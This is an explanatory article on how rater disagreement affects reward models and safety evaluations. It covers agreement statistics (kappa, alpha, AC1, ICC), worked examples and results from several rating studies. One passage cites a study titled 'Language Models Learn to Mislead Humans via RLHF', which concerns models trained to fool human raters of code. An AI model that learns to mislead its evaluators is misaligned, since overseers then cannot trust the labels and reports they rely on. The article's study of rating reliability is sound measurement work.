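# How the unreliability of single raters affects reward models and safety evaluations

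## Raters, labels and what reliability measures

Developers of large language models rely on human judgment in both training and safety evaluation. During training, people compare or score what a model writes, and the developer uses their answers to steer the model toward the kind of writing those people approve of. In safety evaluation, people read the model's responses and decide which ones are unsafe or break a policy. A person who does either job is a rater. An item is what the rater judges, such as a response, a whole conversation or a pair of responses.

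Raters often disagree with one another, and the same rater may answer the same question differently on another day. Many datasets still have only one label per item, so each label reflects whatever was peculiar to that rater or that moment. Working out how much damage this does requires some measurement theory, most of it older than language models.

### Two uses of a human label

A rater reads a prompt, such as a request for help with a cover letter, and picks the better of two responses. The two responses and the rater's choice form a preference pair. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict raters' choices and the developer then trains the language model to maximize the predicted reward. The reward model can score any response, including the vast majority that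 no rater sees.

A pick is a binary choice and a reward is a number, so something has to connect them. The standard connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater picks either one. If A's reward is higher by 1, the predicted chance of picking A is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding rewards that make the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between rewards.

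In a safety evaluation, the rater usually reads one response and marks it safe or unsafe. If raters mark 40 of 1,000 responses unsafe, the measured failure rate is 4%. Raters can distort that figure by missing real failures or by marking acceptable responses as failures. When "positive" means a failure, sensitivity is the probability that a rater marks a real failure as a failure, and specificity is the probability that a rater marks an acceptable response as acceptable. A rater who catches 45 of 50 real failures and passes 931 of 950 acceptable responses has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Papers that treat a correct answer as the positive case swap the names, so a "false positive" is a bad answer that a rater accepted. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both can be described by the flip rate, which is the probability that a label is wrong.

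### The score model

Scores on a scale show the structure of rater error more plainly than binary labels do. The model is a sum:

observed score = item value + rater's consistent bias + rater-by-item deviation + slip

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out four terms for judges rating targets. The item value is the average score the item would get over very many ratings. The bias is the difference between one rater's average and everyone's average. The deviation is the rater's departure from his or her own habits on this particular item, and the slip is random error on that occasion. Olivier Sibony, co-author of the book *Noise*, used plainer names in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, with "level noise" for a rater's generosity or severity, "occasion noise" for the mood of the day, and "idiosyncratic response" for the rest.

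Suppose a response has an item value of 3.2 on a five-point scale. The rater usually scores half a point too high, takes a full point off this response for its bullet lists, and takes off another 0.7 after misreading a sentence. The recorded score is 2, and these parts can't be recovered from it. Shrout and Fleiss point out that the deviation (the reaction to bullet lists) and the slip (the misreading) can't be separated unless raters score the same item more than once. If every item goes to a different set of raters, as is common in crowd work, the bias (the extra half point) can't be separated from them either.

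Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the items. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it for a single rating as

$$\text{single-rater reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{bias}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

where the residual holds the deviation and the slip together. Shrout and Fleiss work through a small case with four judges and six targets. Their figures imply an item variance of about 2.56, a bias variance of 5.25 and a residual variance of 1.02, so the reliability of one judge's score is 2.56 / 8.83, or 0.29. Most of the unwanted variance here is bias. The judges ordered the targets in much the same way, but some of them scored everything far lower than others. Leave the bias out of the denominator and the ratio rises to 0.71.

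The choice between the two figures depends on how the scores are used. If different raters handle different responses and a score below 3 counts as a failure, a severe rater will fail responses that a generous one would pass, so the denominator should include rater bias. If one rater scores everything and only the ranking matters, the bias has no effect and can be left out. In preference pairs, a rater who is half a point too generous is generous to both responses, so the bias cancels, but a preference for long answers does not cancel because it raises the score of one response relative to the other.

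Reliability also depends on how much the items vary. If the raters' bias and residual variances add up to 1, their reliability is 0.5 on a varied set of responses with an item variance of 1. On a more uniform set with an item variance of 0.25, it falls to 0.2, although the raters are no worse. Averaging several raters raises reliability because their individual errors partly cancel.

### Reliable and wrong

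In the score model, an item's value is the average that endless ratings would approach, but the model does not guarantee that this average is correct. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* defines a measure as reliable if it gives similar answers under similar conditions, and valid to the extent that changes in the thing being measured cause changes in the measurement. A score that is mostly noise cannot track anything closely, so low reliability limits validity, but high reliability does not guarantee validity.

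The same post has a case from advertising. Generalist raters judged whether ads broke a Google policy, some with an old set of labeling tools and some with a new one, and a group of experts judged the ads as well. The raters with the old tools flagged too many ads, yet they agreed with one another more than the experts did. The raters with the new tools agreed less among themselves, but their combined labels came much closer to the experts' combined labels. On agreement alone, Google would have kept the worse tools. (Experts are people too, so "valid" here means close to expert opinion.)

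Computer programs allow a harder test of raters because their correctness can be checked without relying on opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave engineering and computer science students ten minutes to decide whether a model-written program was correct, then compared their verdicts with the results of thorough unit tests. Different students' ratings correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. If correctness alone had explained the agreement between raters, a single rating would have correlated with it at about 0.79, the square root of 0.63. By the same arithmetic, even the average of an unlimited number of such raters would correlate with correctness at only about 0.62. These estimates are rough, since correctness is yes-or-no and the classical formulas suit continuous scores better, but the shortfall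 is large. It may come from the way the students tested the programs. In a pilot, they typically wrote two or three simple tests per program with easy inputs, so most of them would miss the same bug if it appeared only on difficult inputs. The programs came from a small, now old model, but there is little reason to expect stronger models to write bugs that are easier to spot.

Raters also share mistakes on more subjective tasks, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, where raters can agree closely on which students are engaged while an AI system built on their labels systematically misses the quiet ones. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which the majority of human raters disagreed with the majority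 of three language models about intent. It found two systematic failures among the human raters, one of which was choosing a single category of harm when several applied.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on label quality and reports interviews with ten people who had worked on labeling projects. It concludes that teams commonly treat rater agreement as their main sign of quality, and that they are mistaken when they substitute it for validity.

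### Slips, biases and conflicting standards

A slip is an error that the same rater would probably not repeat. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) lists fatigue, lapses of attention and limits of memory among the causes. Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme case in PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of chatbot responses. One rater scored the same exchange, a user's hello and a stock greeting in reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They attribute this more to the rater having no opinion to report than to carelessness, which seems right for a greeting. Either way, the variation is not evidence about the item. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation* also counts poor domain knowledge as a source of random error, but that fits less well, because a rater who knows nothing about drug interactions will miss the same dangerous advice every time,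 as will everyone else with the same gap.

Consistent rater bias, such as general severity, leniency or a stable misreading of the task, repeats across ratings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in DICES, a safety dataset in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had written something harmful, even if the model had answered safely. These raters would pass any test of self-consistency, but they were wrong because the instructions were to judge the model's response.

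Other disagreements in the same data cannot be resolved this way. Some raters marked a response unsafe when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts' reference labels called these responses safe, but the policy did not specify whether deflection was sufficient, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the dissenting raters' view was reasonable. The word "helpful" is similarly ambiguous in preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each can apply that reading with perfect consistency. In some pairs, neither response may be better. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found near-equivalent preference pairs among the faulty items in benchmarks. It argues that such pairs can still serve as training data, where noise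 averages out over many examples, but make poor test questions, where each label is treated as the truth.

Each source calls for a different fix, but a plain majority vote treats them all as slips. Having more raters per item reduces the effect of slips, and training or recalibration can reduce a bias. A conflict of standards needs a clearer policy or a decision about whose standard should govern. Oesterling and colleagues observe that these two remedies overlap, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. Harvey and colleagues divide the sources more finely into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater.

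The variance terms cannot identify which disagreements come from conflicting standards, because these disagreements may fall in the residual along with slips or look exactly like differences in severity. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses on mental health averaged 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64 on a five-point scale. Jafari, Rust and colleagues traced the gaps to different clinical standards only by interviewing the psychiatrists.

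### From disagreement to error

Two hypothetical raters give the same binary label to 74.5% of items and disagree on the other 25.5%. Each rater's error rate can be well below 25.5%. Suppose each rater flips the correct label with probability p, independently of the other rater and whichever label is correct. They disagree when exactly one of them flips, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.255 gives p = 0.15, taking the solution in which raters are right more often than wrong. This 15% error rate depends entirely on the assumptions, and the same 25.5% disagreement fits very different situations. The figures below are calculations.

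| What lies behind the 25.5% disagreement | Error rate of each rater |
|---|---|
| Independent flips, equally likely in both directions | 15% |
| One rater is always right | 0% and 25.5% |
| Both raters get the same 10% of items wrong and flip independently on the rest | about 25% |
| Each rater applies a different standard without a slip, and nothing settles which is right | no error rate exists |

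When a binary item has a correct answer, each disagreement between two raters contains exactly one wrong label. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half their disagreement rate, or 12.75%. It could be higher, because agreement data cannot show how often both raters chose the same wrong label.

The 15% assumes that raters' errors are independent and symmetric, and both assumptions are open to doubt. The programming study suggests that raters miss the same bugs, which would mean their errors aren't independent. Symmetry is even more doubtful. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who contradicted themselves more often also rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. These raters may miss harm more often than they overstate it, although purely random answers would also lower their ratings if most of the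 prompts were harmful.

Disagreement between raters is an even less reliable sign of error for preference pairs, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each rater some probability of choosing either response. When the responses' rewards differ by 1, each rater picks the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and two independent raters disagree on 39% of such pairs. The formula does not distinguish a rater who misread response A from one who understood it and preferred B.

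## Choosing an agreement statistic

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label (74.5% in the running example). It is easy to understand, but it can be very high even when the raters mark none of the same items. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a text of over 19,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks), of which only about 200 describe the renaming of a gene. Two raters could each mark a completely different set of 200 tokens and still agree on 98% of the text.

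Most agreement statistics compare the observed agreement with the amount expected by chance. They differ in how they define chance agreement, how heavily they penalize near misses, and whether they count a strict rater and a lenient one as disagreeing when both rank the items in the same order. The same ratings can therefore give a result close to 1 or below 0, depending on the statistic. All of these statistics need at least two ratings of the same item, so none of them works on a dataset with one label per item.

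### Labels in categories

With more than two raters, raw agreement is the share of agreeing pairs of raters. If c raters label each of I items, and n_ik of them give item i the label k, then

$$P_o = \frac{1}{I\,c\,(c-1)} \sum_i \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

Three raters who answer safe, safe and unsafe form three pairs, one of which agrees, so the agreement on that item is 1/3.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two raters who both label every item:

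$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same number of each label but assigned them to the items at random. If rater A marks a share p_A of the responses unsafe and rater B a share p_B, then P_e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B). Kappa is 1 when the raters fully agree, 0 when their agreement equals P_e, and negative when it is lower. In the running example, if each rater marks half of the responses unsafe, P_e is 0.5 and kappa works out to 0.49.

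Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item and pools their labels. If q_k is the share of all labels that fall in category k, then P_e is the sum of the q_k². The two-rater version is Scott's pi. Pooling matters when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose A marks 30 of 100 responses unsafe and B marks only 10, all of them among A's 30. They agree on 80 responses. Cohen's kappa is 0.41 and Scott's pi is 0.38, because Cohen's formula gives a lower chance agreement when the raters have different habits. Cohen's kappa therefore favors a pair who differ in severity over an equally strict pair who agree just as often, which is a drawback if the labels will be used to calculate a failure rate. Artstein warns that papers call both coefficients simply "kappa", although they are not compatible.

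Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_k \sum_l n_k\, n_l\, d(k,l)$$

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same item. D_e is the average distance between any two of the N ratings in the dataset, regardless of item. n_k is the number of ratings in category k. The researcher chooses the distance d. For unordered categories, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference, so 2 and 5 are nine times as far apart as 2 and 3.

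Alpha's great convenience is that it accepts any number of raters and gaps in the data. An item with five ratings and an item with two can both contribute, and an item with a single rating drops out. With unordered categories and no gaps, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, and the difference shrinks as the number of ratings grows. (James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa. That is nearly right when both raters use each label equally often, but otherwise the match is with Scott's pi.)

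Some categories have an order, such as safe, controversial and unsafe, and a disagreement between neighbors is then less serious than one between the extremes. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a cost:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here o_ij is the share of items that A puts in category i and B in category j, e_ij is the share expected if their labels were unrelated, and v_ij is the weight given to that disagreement. A linear weight is the number of steps between the two labels, and a quadratic weight is the square of that number. A split between safe and unsafe therefore counts twice as much as one between safe and controversial under linear weights, and four times as much under quadratic weights.

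### When one label is rare

Agreement statistics differ most when one label is much more common than the other, as in most safety evaluations. Suppose two raters, A and B, read 100 responses. Both mark 90 as safe, A alone marks 5 as unsafe, and B alone marks 5 others as unsafe. On a different set of 100 responses, they agree that 45 are safe and 45 are unsafe. Of the remaining 10, A alone marks 5 as unsafe and B alone marks the other 5 as unsafe.

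| | Mostly safe responses | Evenly divided responses |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe / both unsafe / split | 90 / 0 / 10 | 45 / 45 / 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| When one rater marks unsafe, how often the other does too | 0% | 90% |

Raw agreement is the share of responses to which both raters gave the same label. Kappa compares it with the agreement expected from two people who each mark 5 responses in 100 as unsafe at random. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of responses, slightly more than these raters did, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or −0.05. This gives no evidence that the raters tended to mark the same responses as unsafe. On the evenly divided set, random marking would produce only 50% agreement, far below the observed 90%.

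Low kappas at high agreement are common enough to have a name, the kappa paradox. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for K categories is

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_k q_k (1 - q_k)$$

For two labels, AC1's chance term is 2q(1 − q), where q is the pooled share of unsafe labels. The formula assumes that raters guess only on difficult items. Two guesses between two labels match half the time, and the formula estimates the share of items that involve a guess as 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels divide evenly and almost 0 when nearly all of them are the same. In the mostly safe set, q is 0.05, so the chance term is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, the chance term cannot exceed 0.5,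 even if some raters answer completely at random.

There are good arguments for AC1. If 95% of the responses are plainly safe, two careful raters will agree on nearly all of them because they read them correctly, yet kappa's chance term counts most of that agreement as luck. Kappa is also unstable when few responses are labeled unsafe. If rater B had also marked one of A's five unsafe responses as unsafe, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.13, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.89 to 0.90. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-extracted legal reasoning, prefers a weighted relative of AC1 for rating scales where one score dominated because of this instability. In the same study, linearly weighted kappa was an unremarkable 0.91 on a count with well-spread values. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to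 sample than several versions of kappa.

A statistic can achieve this kind of stability by measuring something less demanding. Menzner and Leidner point out that AC1 can be positive even when raters label independently of each other. In the example above, two people who each marked 5 responses in 100 as unsafe at random would get an AC1 of about 0.90 on average, slightly higher than that of the two raters. When a label is very rare, AC1's chance term is close to zero, so AC1 adds little information beyond raw agreement.

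The running example illustrates the objection. Suppose both raters flip 15% of labels, independently and in both directions. They agree on 74.5% of responses whatever the share of unsafe ones. If half of the responses are unsafe, kappa and AC1 are both 0.49. If 5% are unsafe, kappa falls to 0.15 and AC1 rises to 0.63. The raters still flip 15% of labels, but their unsafe labels are now less reliable. Each rater marks 18.5% of the responses unsafe, and only 23% of those labels are right. AC1 rises even though the labels that matter for estimating the failure rate have become less accurate.

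In an extreme case from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), one of two raters gave every item in some subsets the dominant label, so kappa for those subsets was necessarily 0.000. If rater A marks everything safe, the raters agree wherever B marks safe, and random marking at the same rates would produce the same agreement. The paper attributes the zeros to the kappa paradox and takes AC1 and raw agreement as evidence of strong reliability. That seems too generous. A rater who never uses a label has given no evidence of being able to recognize when it applies, and a kappa of zero fairly reflects this.

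Real safety labels usually fall between these extremes. For *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, two experts labeled 1,440 model responses (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports Cohen's kappa, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 1/K for K labels, or 50% for two.

| What the experts labeled | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
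|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, two classes | 85.8% | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.721 |
| Safety, three classes | 78.1% | 0.598 | 0.672 | 0.701 |
| Whether the model refused | 90.8% | 0.669 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Variety of Arabic, six classes | 98.1% | 0.419 | 0.977 | 0.981 |

Agreement on the three-class safety labels is 0.598, 0.672 or 0.701, depending on the formula. The formulas differ only in the term for chance agreement, which works out to 46%, 33% and 27% respectively. With two classes, the three figures are almost the same because the labels divided nearly evenly. For the variety of Arabic, the right statistic depends on the use, because the vast majority of responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. The experts will nearly always give a response the same label, but it is much less certain that they can pick out the few responses in a dialect. The 95% interval for kappa is wide, from 0.23 to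 0.59, because there were so few of these responses.

AC1 has a weighted form, AC2, for ordered categories. *PrivDev* (2026) gives the quadratic weights, which act as partial credit for a near miss:

$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{s_k - s_l}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\right)^2$$

On a five-point scale, scores one point apart get 94% of the credit for a match, and scores two points apart get 75%. Combined with a low chance term, this can make agreement look much better than it is. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had raters score the harmfulness of responses from eight models, all now superseded. The two statistics were close for GPT-4o, with an alpha of 0.936 and an AC2 of 0.948. But alpha was 0.360 and AC2 was 0.962 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they were 0.276 and 0.928 for GPT-5. The raters were therefore more reliable on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on GPT-4o according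 to AC2, but far less reliable according to alpha. Ford and colleagues attribute the gap between the statistics to disagreements between neighboring scores. But alpha also gives these disagreements little weight when it uses squared distances, so the chance terms may explain more of the gap.

Rarity causes another problem when raters tick every category of harm that applies. Two raters who both leave a box empty count as agreeing on it. Menzner and Leidner compare this with the drawing that people see as either a rabbit or a duck. Raters who disagree about which animal it shows will still agree that it is not a horse or a cow, so adding animals to the list raises the agreement without making the raters any better. A list of twelve hazards can have the same effect. Averaging over the categories does not solve the problem, because different formulas give them different weights. When the boxes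 are pooled into one coefficient, a category that raters tick 1% of the time has a calculated weight of 0.02 under a Fleiss-type formula and 0.98 under AC1. A category that they tick half the time has a weight of 0.5 under both. It is safer to report each category separately.

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results and reporting it with raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative statistic. For safety labels, the last row of the rare-label example is also worth reporting. It gives the chance that a second rater chooses a label when the first has. For a label with frequency q, this is q + (1 − q)κ, where κ is Fleiss' kappa. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), raters answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. By this formula, when one rater said yes, another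 did so about 48% of the time, which is easier to interpret than either coefficient.

### Numerical scores

The usual statistic for scores on a scale is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the ratio of item variance to total variance in the score model. Shrout and Fleiss distinguished six forms, and McGraw and Wong expanded the list to ten in 1996. Which form to use depends on how the study is designed and how the scores will be used.

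If each item goes to a different set of raters, the one-way ICC is the only option. If the same raters score every item, a two-way ICC can separate their bias from other error. A two-way random model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, such as all the contractors a company might hire, and a two-way mixed model treats them as the only raters of interest. Absolute agreement counts differences in severity between raters as error, and consistency leaves them out. Shrout and Fleiss paired random raters with absolute agreement, in ICC(2,1), and fixed raters with consistency, in ICC(3,1). McGraw and Wong separated the two decisions, writing ICC(A,1) for absolute agreement and ICC(C,1) for consistency, because someone might want absolute agreement for fixed raters, to know whether two particular raters give the same scores. The calculation is the same for random and fixed raters,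 but the result applies to a different population.

All the forms use four quantities from an analysis of variance with n items and k raters. B is k times the variance of the item averages. R is n times the variance of the rater averages. W is the variance of the scores within each item, averaged over all items. E is the mean square of what remains after removing the item and rater averages.

| Form | One rating | Average of k ratings |
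|---|---|---|
| One-way: ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) | (B − W) / B |
| Two-way, absolute agreement: ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n) | (B − E) / (B + (R − E)/n) |
| Two-way, consistency: ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E) | (B − E) / B |

Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, equals ICC(3,k). It therefore ignores differences in severity between raters and measures the reliability of their average rating, which is often much higher than that of a single rating. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Krippendorff's alpha for a single grade was 0.571, and ICC(1,k) for the panel's mean grade was 0.802. Only the lower figure is relevant to a dataset with one rating per item.

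A small example shows how far the single-rating forms can diverge. Rater A gives four responses the scores 3, 4, 5 and 4, and rater B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 2. The raters rank the responses identically, but B is always two points lower. The item averages are 2, 3, 4 and 3, which makes B = 1.33, R = 8, W = 2 and E = 0. The results are:

- ICC(3,1) = 1.33 / 1.33 = 1.00
- ICC(2,1) = 1.33 / (1.33 + 4) = 0.25
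- ICC(1,1) = (1.33 − 2) / (1.33 + 2) = −0.20
- Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances = 1 − 4 / 3.43 = −0.17

Alpha is negative here because the two scores for any one response differ by 2, a squared distance of 4, while two scores drawn from anywhere in the data have an average squared distance of only 3.43. This disagreement is entirely a constant offset, and subtracting each rater's average would remove it. A negative alpha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that raters contradict each other or have misunderstood the task, though people often read it that way. When alpha is negative, as Jafari and colleagues found among their psychiatrists, researchers should compare ICC(2,1) with ICC(3,1) before concluding that the raters saw different things in the responses. If both are low, the raters do order the items differently.

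The one-way figure is lower than ICC(2,1) because the one-way form is wrong for this design. It assumes that each response had its own raters, whose biases would have spread out the item averages as well as the scores within each item. Here the same two raters scored every response, so the offset between them inflates W and adds nothing to B. The same thing happens in Shrout and Fleiss's data, where ICC(1,1) is 0.17, ICC(2,1) is 0.29 and ICC(3,1) is 0.71.

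Whether the offset matters depends on how the scores are used. If a score below 3 counts as a failure, A finds no failures in the four responses and B finds three, so the measured failure rate is 0% or 75% depending on the rater. If the aim is to find the best response, the offset has no effect, because both raters choose the third one.

### Where the cutoffs come from

Most papers compare their coefficient with a published scale. The best known is from Landis and Koch (1977), who called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but offered them as a useful guide. Domenic Cicchetti's 1994 scale, written for people choosing psychological tests, has different boundaries and labels: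 below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent.

Krippendorff was stricter, asking for at least 0.8 and allowing values between 0.667 and 0.8 only for tentative conclusions. Both thresholds come from a 1969 study of television violence that he worked on, where the team adopted them as a policy for deciding which variables to report. Artstein traces the 0.8 standard in computational linguistics to Jean Carletta, who took it from Krippendorff. None of these scales came from measuring how much a given level of disagreement harms a trained model or distorts a failure rate.

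Under the assumptions of the running example, kappa can be roughly converted into an error rate. If half of the items are unsafe, kappa equals (1 − 2p)², where p is the flip rate. A kappa of 0.8 then corresponds to a flip rate of about 5%, and 0.667 to about 9%. The running example's 15% gives a kappa of 0.49, which Landis and Koch would call moderate, Cicchetti fair and Krippendorff unusable. If only 5% of the items are unsafe, reaching 0.8 requires a flip rate of about 1%. These calculations show that the accuracy raters need to meet a fixed cutoff depends heavily on the share of their items that are unsafe.

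Applying a scale made for kappa to AC1 is also misleading, because the two statistics can differ widely on the same ratings. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in videos, reports AC1 values from 0.782 to 0.947 for its quality checks and calls them substantial to near-perfect on the Landis and Koch scale. On its surgery videos, raw agreement was 83% and AC1 was 0.782. If the decisions were yes-or-no, these values imply a pooled kappa of only about 0.2, which is slight to fair on the same scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the scale to AC1, since kappa and AC1 values are not comparable. Similarly, agreement on the same SalamahBench three-class safety labels is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1.

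A single coefficient can also hide near-chance agreement on part of the data. Artstein describes a study in which four raters scored the coherence of a conversational character's responses from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 for the whole set, just short of Krippendorff's standard, and 0.794 for direct answers. For the evasive, off-topic responses, which made up about half of the data, it was only 0.097. The raters agreed that evasive responses were generally less coherent than direct ones, which raised the overall figure. A safety dataset that mixes small talk with borderline medical advice could likewise pass a reliability check even if raters barely agreed about the medical advice. Calculating agreement for each kind of item, as well as for the whole set, would reveal the problem.

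These checks matter because researchers often use them to decide whether later items get a second rater. For SalamahBench, two experts labeled the harmfulness of 500 prompts and agreed on 94.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.820. Based on this agreement, Abdelnasser and colleagues had one rater label each of the remaining 10,254 prompts. If every prompt has a correct label, 5.6% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 2.8%. With two equally accurate raters, that would mean about 290 wrong labels among the single-rated prompts, and more if the raters share mistakes. Using single raters was a sound decision by most conventions, but whether 290 errors are acceptable depends on how the dataset is used, and scales that rate agreement with adjectives don't account for that.

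### Matching the statistic to the data

The absolute level of the ratings matters for failure rates, but less for rankings when the same raters score every item. For preference pairs, kappa, alpha, PABAK and AC1 come out almost the same, because developers normally shuffle the order of the two responses, so each position is chosen about half the time and chance agreement is near 50%.

Each main statistic in the table measures the reliability of one rating. If the final label is the average of k scores, the matching ICC form has k in place of 1. A report that uses any of the statistics for categories should also give the raw agreement and the frequency of each label.

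| Labels | Raters | Missing ratings | One label rare | Absolute level matters | Main statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Same two on every item | No | No | Less | Cohen's kappa |
| Unordered categories | Same number on every item, interchangeable | No | No | Yes | Fleiss' kappa |
| Unordered categories | Any number | Yes | No | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha, match-or-mismatch distance |
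| Safe or unsafe, few unsafe | Any number | Either | Yes | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha, with agreement on the unsafe label and the number of unsafe labels; AC1 only as an alternative |
| Preference pairs in shuffled order | Any number | Either | No | No | Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa |
| Ordered categories | Same two on every item | No | No | Yes | Weighted kappa |
| Ordered categories | Any number | Yes | Either | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal distance |
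| Numerical scores | Different raters for each item | No | Not applicable | Yes | ICC(1,1) |
| Numerical scores | Same raters on every item | No | Not applicable | Yes | ICC(2,1) |
| Numerical scores | Same raters on every item | No | Not applicable | No, ranking only | ICC(3,1) |
| Numerical scores | Any number | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance |

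## From one rater to a pool of raters

Datasets often include only the average or majority label of several raters. This pooled label can be far more reliable than any single rating. The gain depends largely on whether the raters make their mistakes independently, which can't be determined from their agreement with one another.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose k different raters score each item, and combine each rater's bias, deviation and slip into one error. All k scores contain the same item value, so averaging them does not change the item variance. The errors partly cancel. If they are independent and each has variance σ²_error, their sum has variance kσ²_error, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². The average therefore has an error variance of σ²_error/k, and the pooled reliability is

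$$R_k = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/k}$$

Setting k to 1 gives the single-rater reliability R_1, so the ratio of error variance to item variance is (1 − R_1)/R_1. Substituting that ratio gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

In Shrout and Fleiss's example, one judge's score has a reliability of 0.29, and the formula gives 0.62 for the average of four judges.

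Averaging the ratings of k raters divides each part of the error variance by k. For the mean of four psychiatrists' ratings of depressed patients, *The improved Clinical Global Impression Scale (iCGI)* divides both the variance between raters and the residual variance by four and leaves the variance between patients unchanged. Both parts of the error shrink only because the ratings come from four different people. If one rater scored a response four times, averaging would reduce the effect of slips, but not the effect of the rater's severity or dislike of bullet lists.

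The formula also assumes that added raters are as good as the existing ones and correlate with them equally well. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five language models from different providers, for which this is only roughly true, and treats the result as an upper bound. That caution is sensible, but reliability could exceed the bound if the added raters are better than the existing ones.

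### The WordSim-353 test

In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), Ka Wong and Praveen Paritosh of Google Research tested these predictions on real ratings from WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to test how well software judges similarity of meaning. The same 13 people had rated every pair from 1 to 10. Researchers who use WordSim-353 as a benchmark rely only on the mean of the 13 ratings, but the reliability published with the dataset, about 0.6, was for individual ratings. Wong and Paritosh calculated a reliability of 0.590 for a single rating and 0.950 for the mean of 13.

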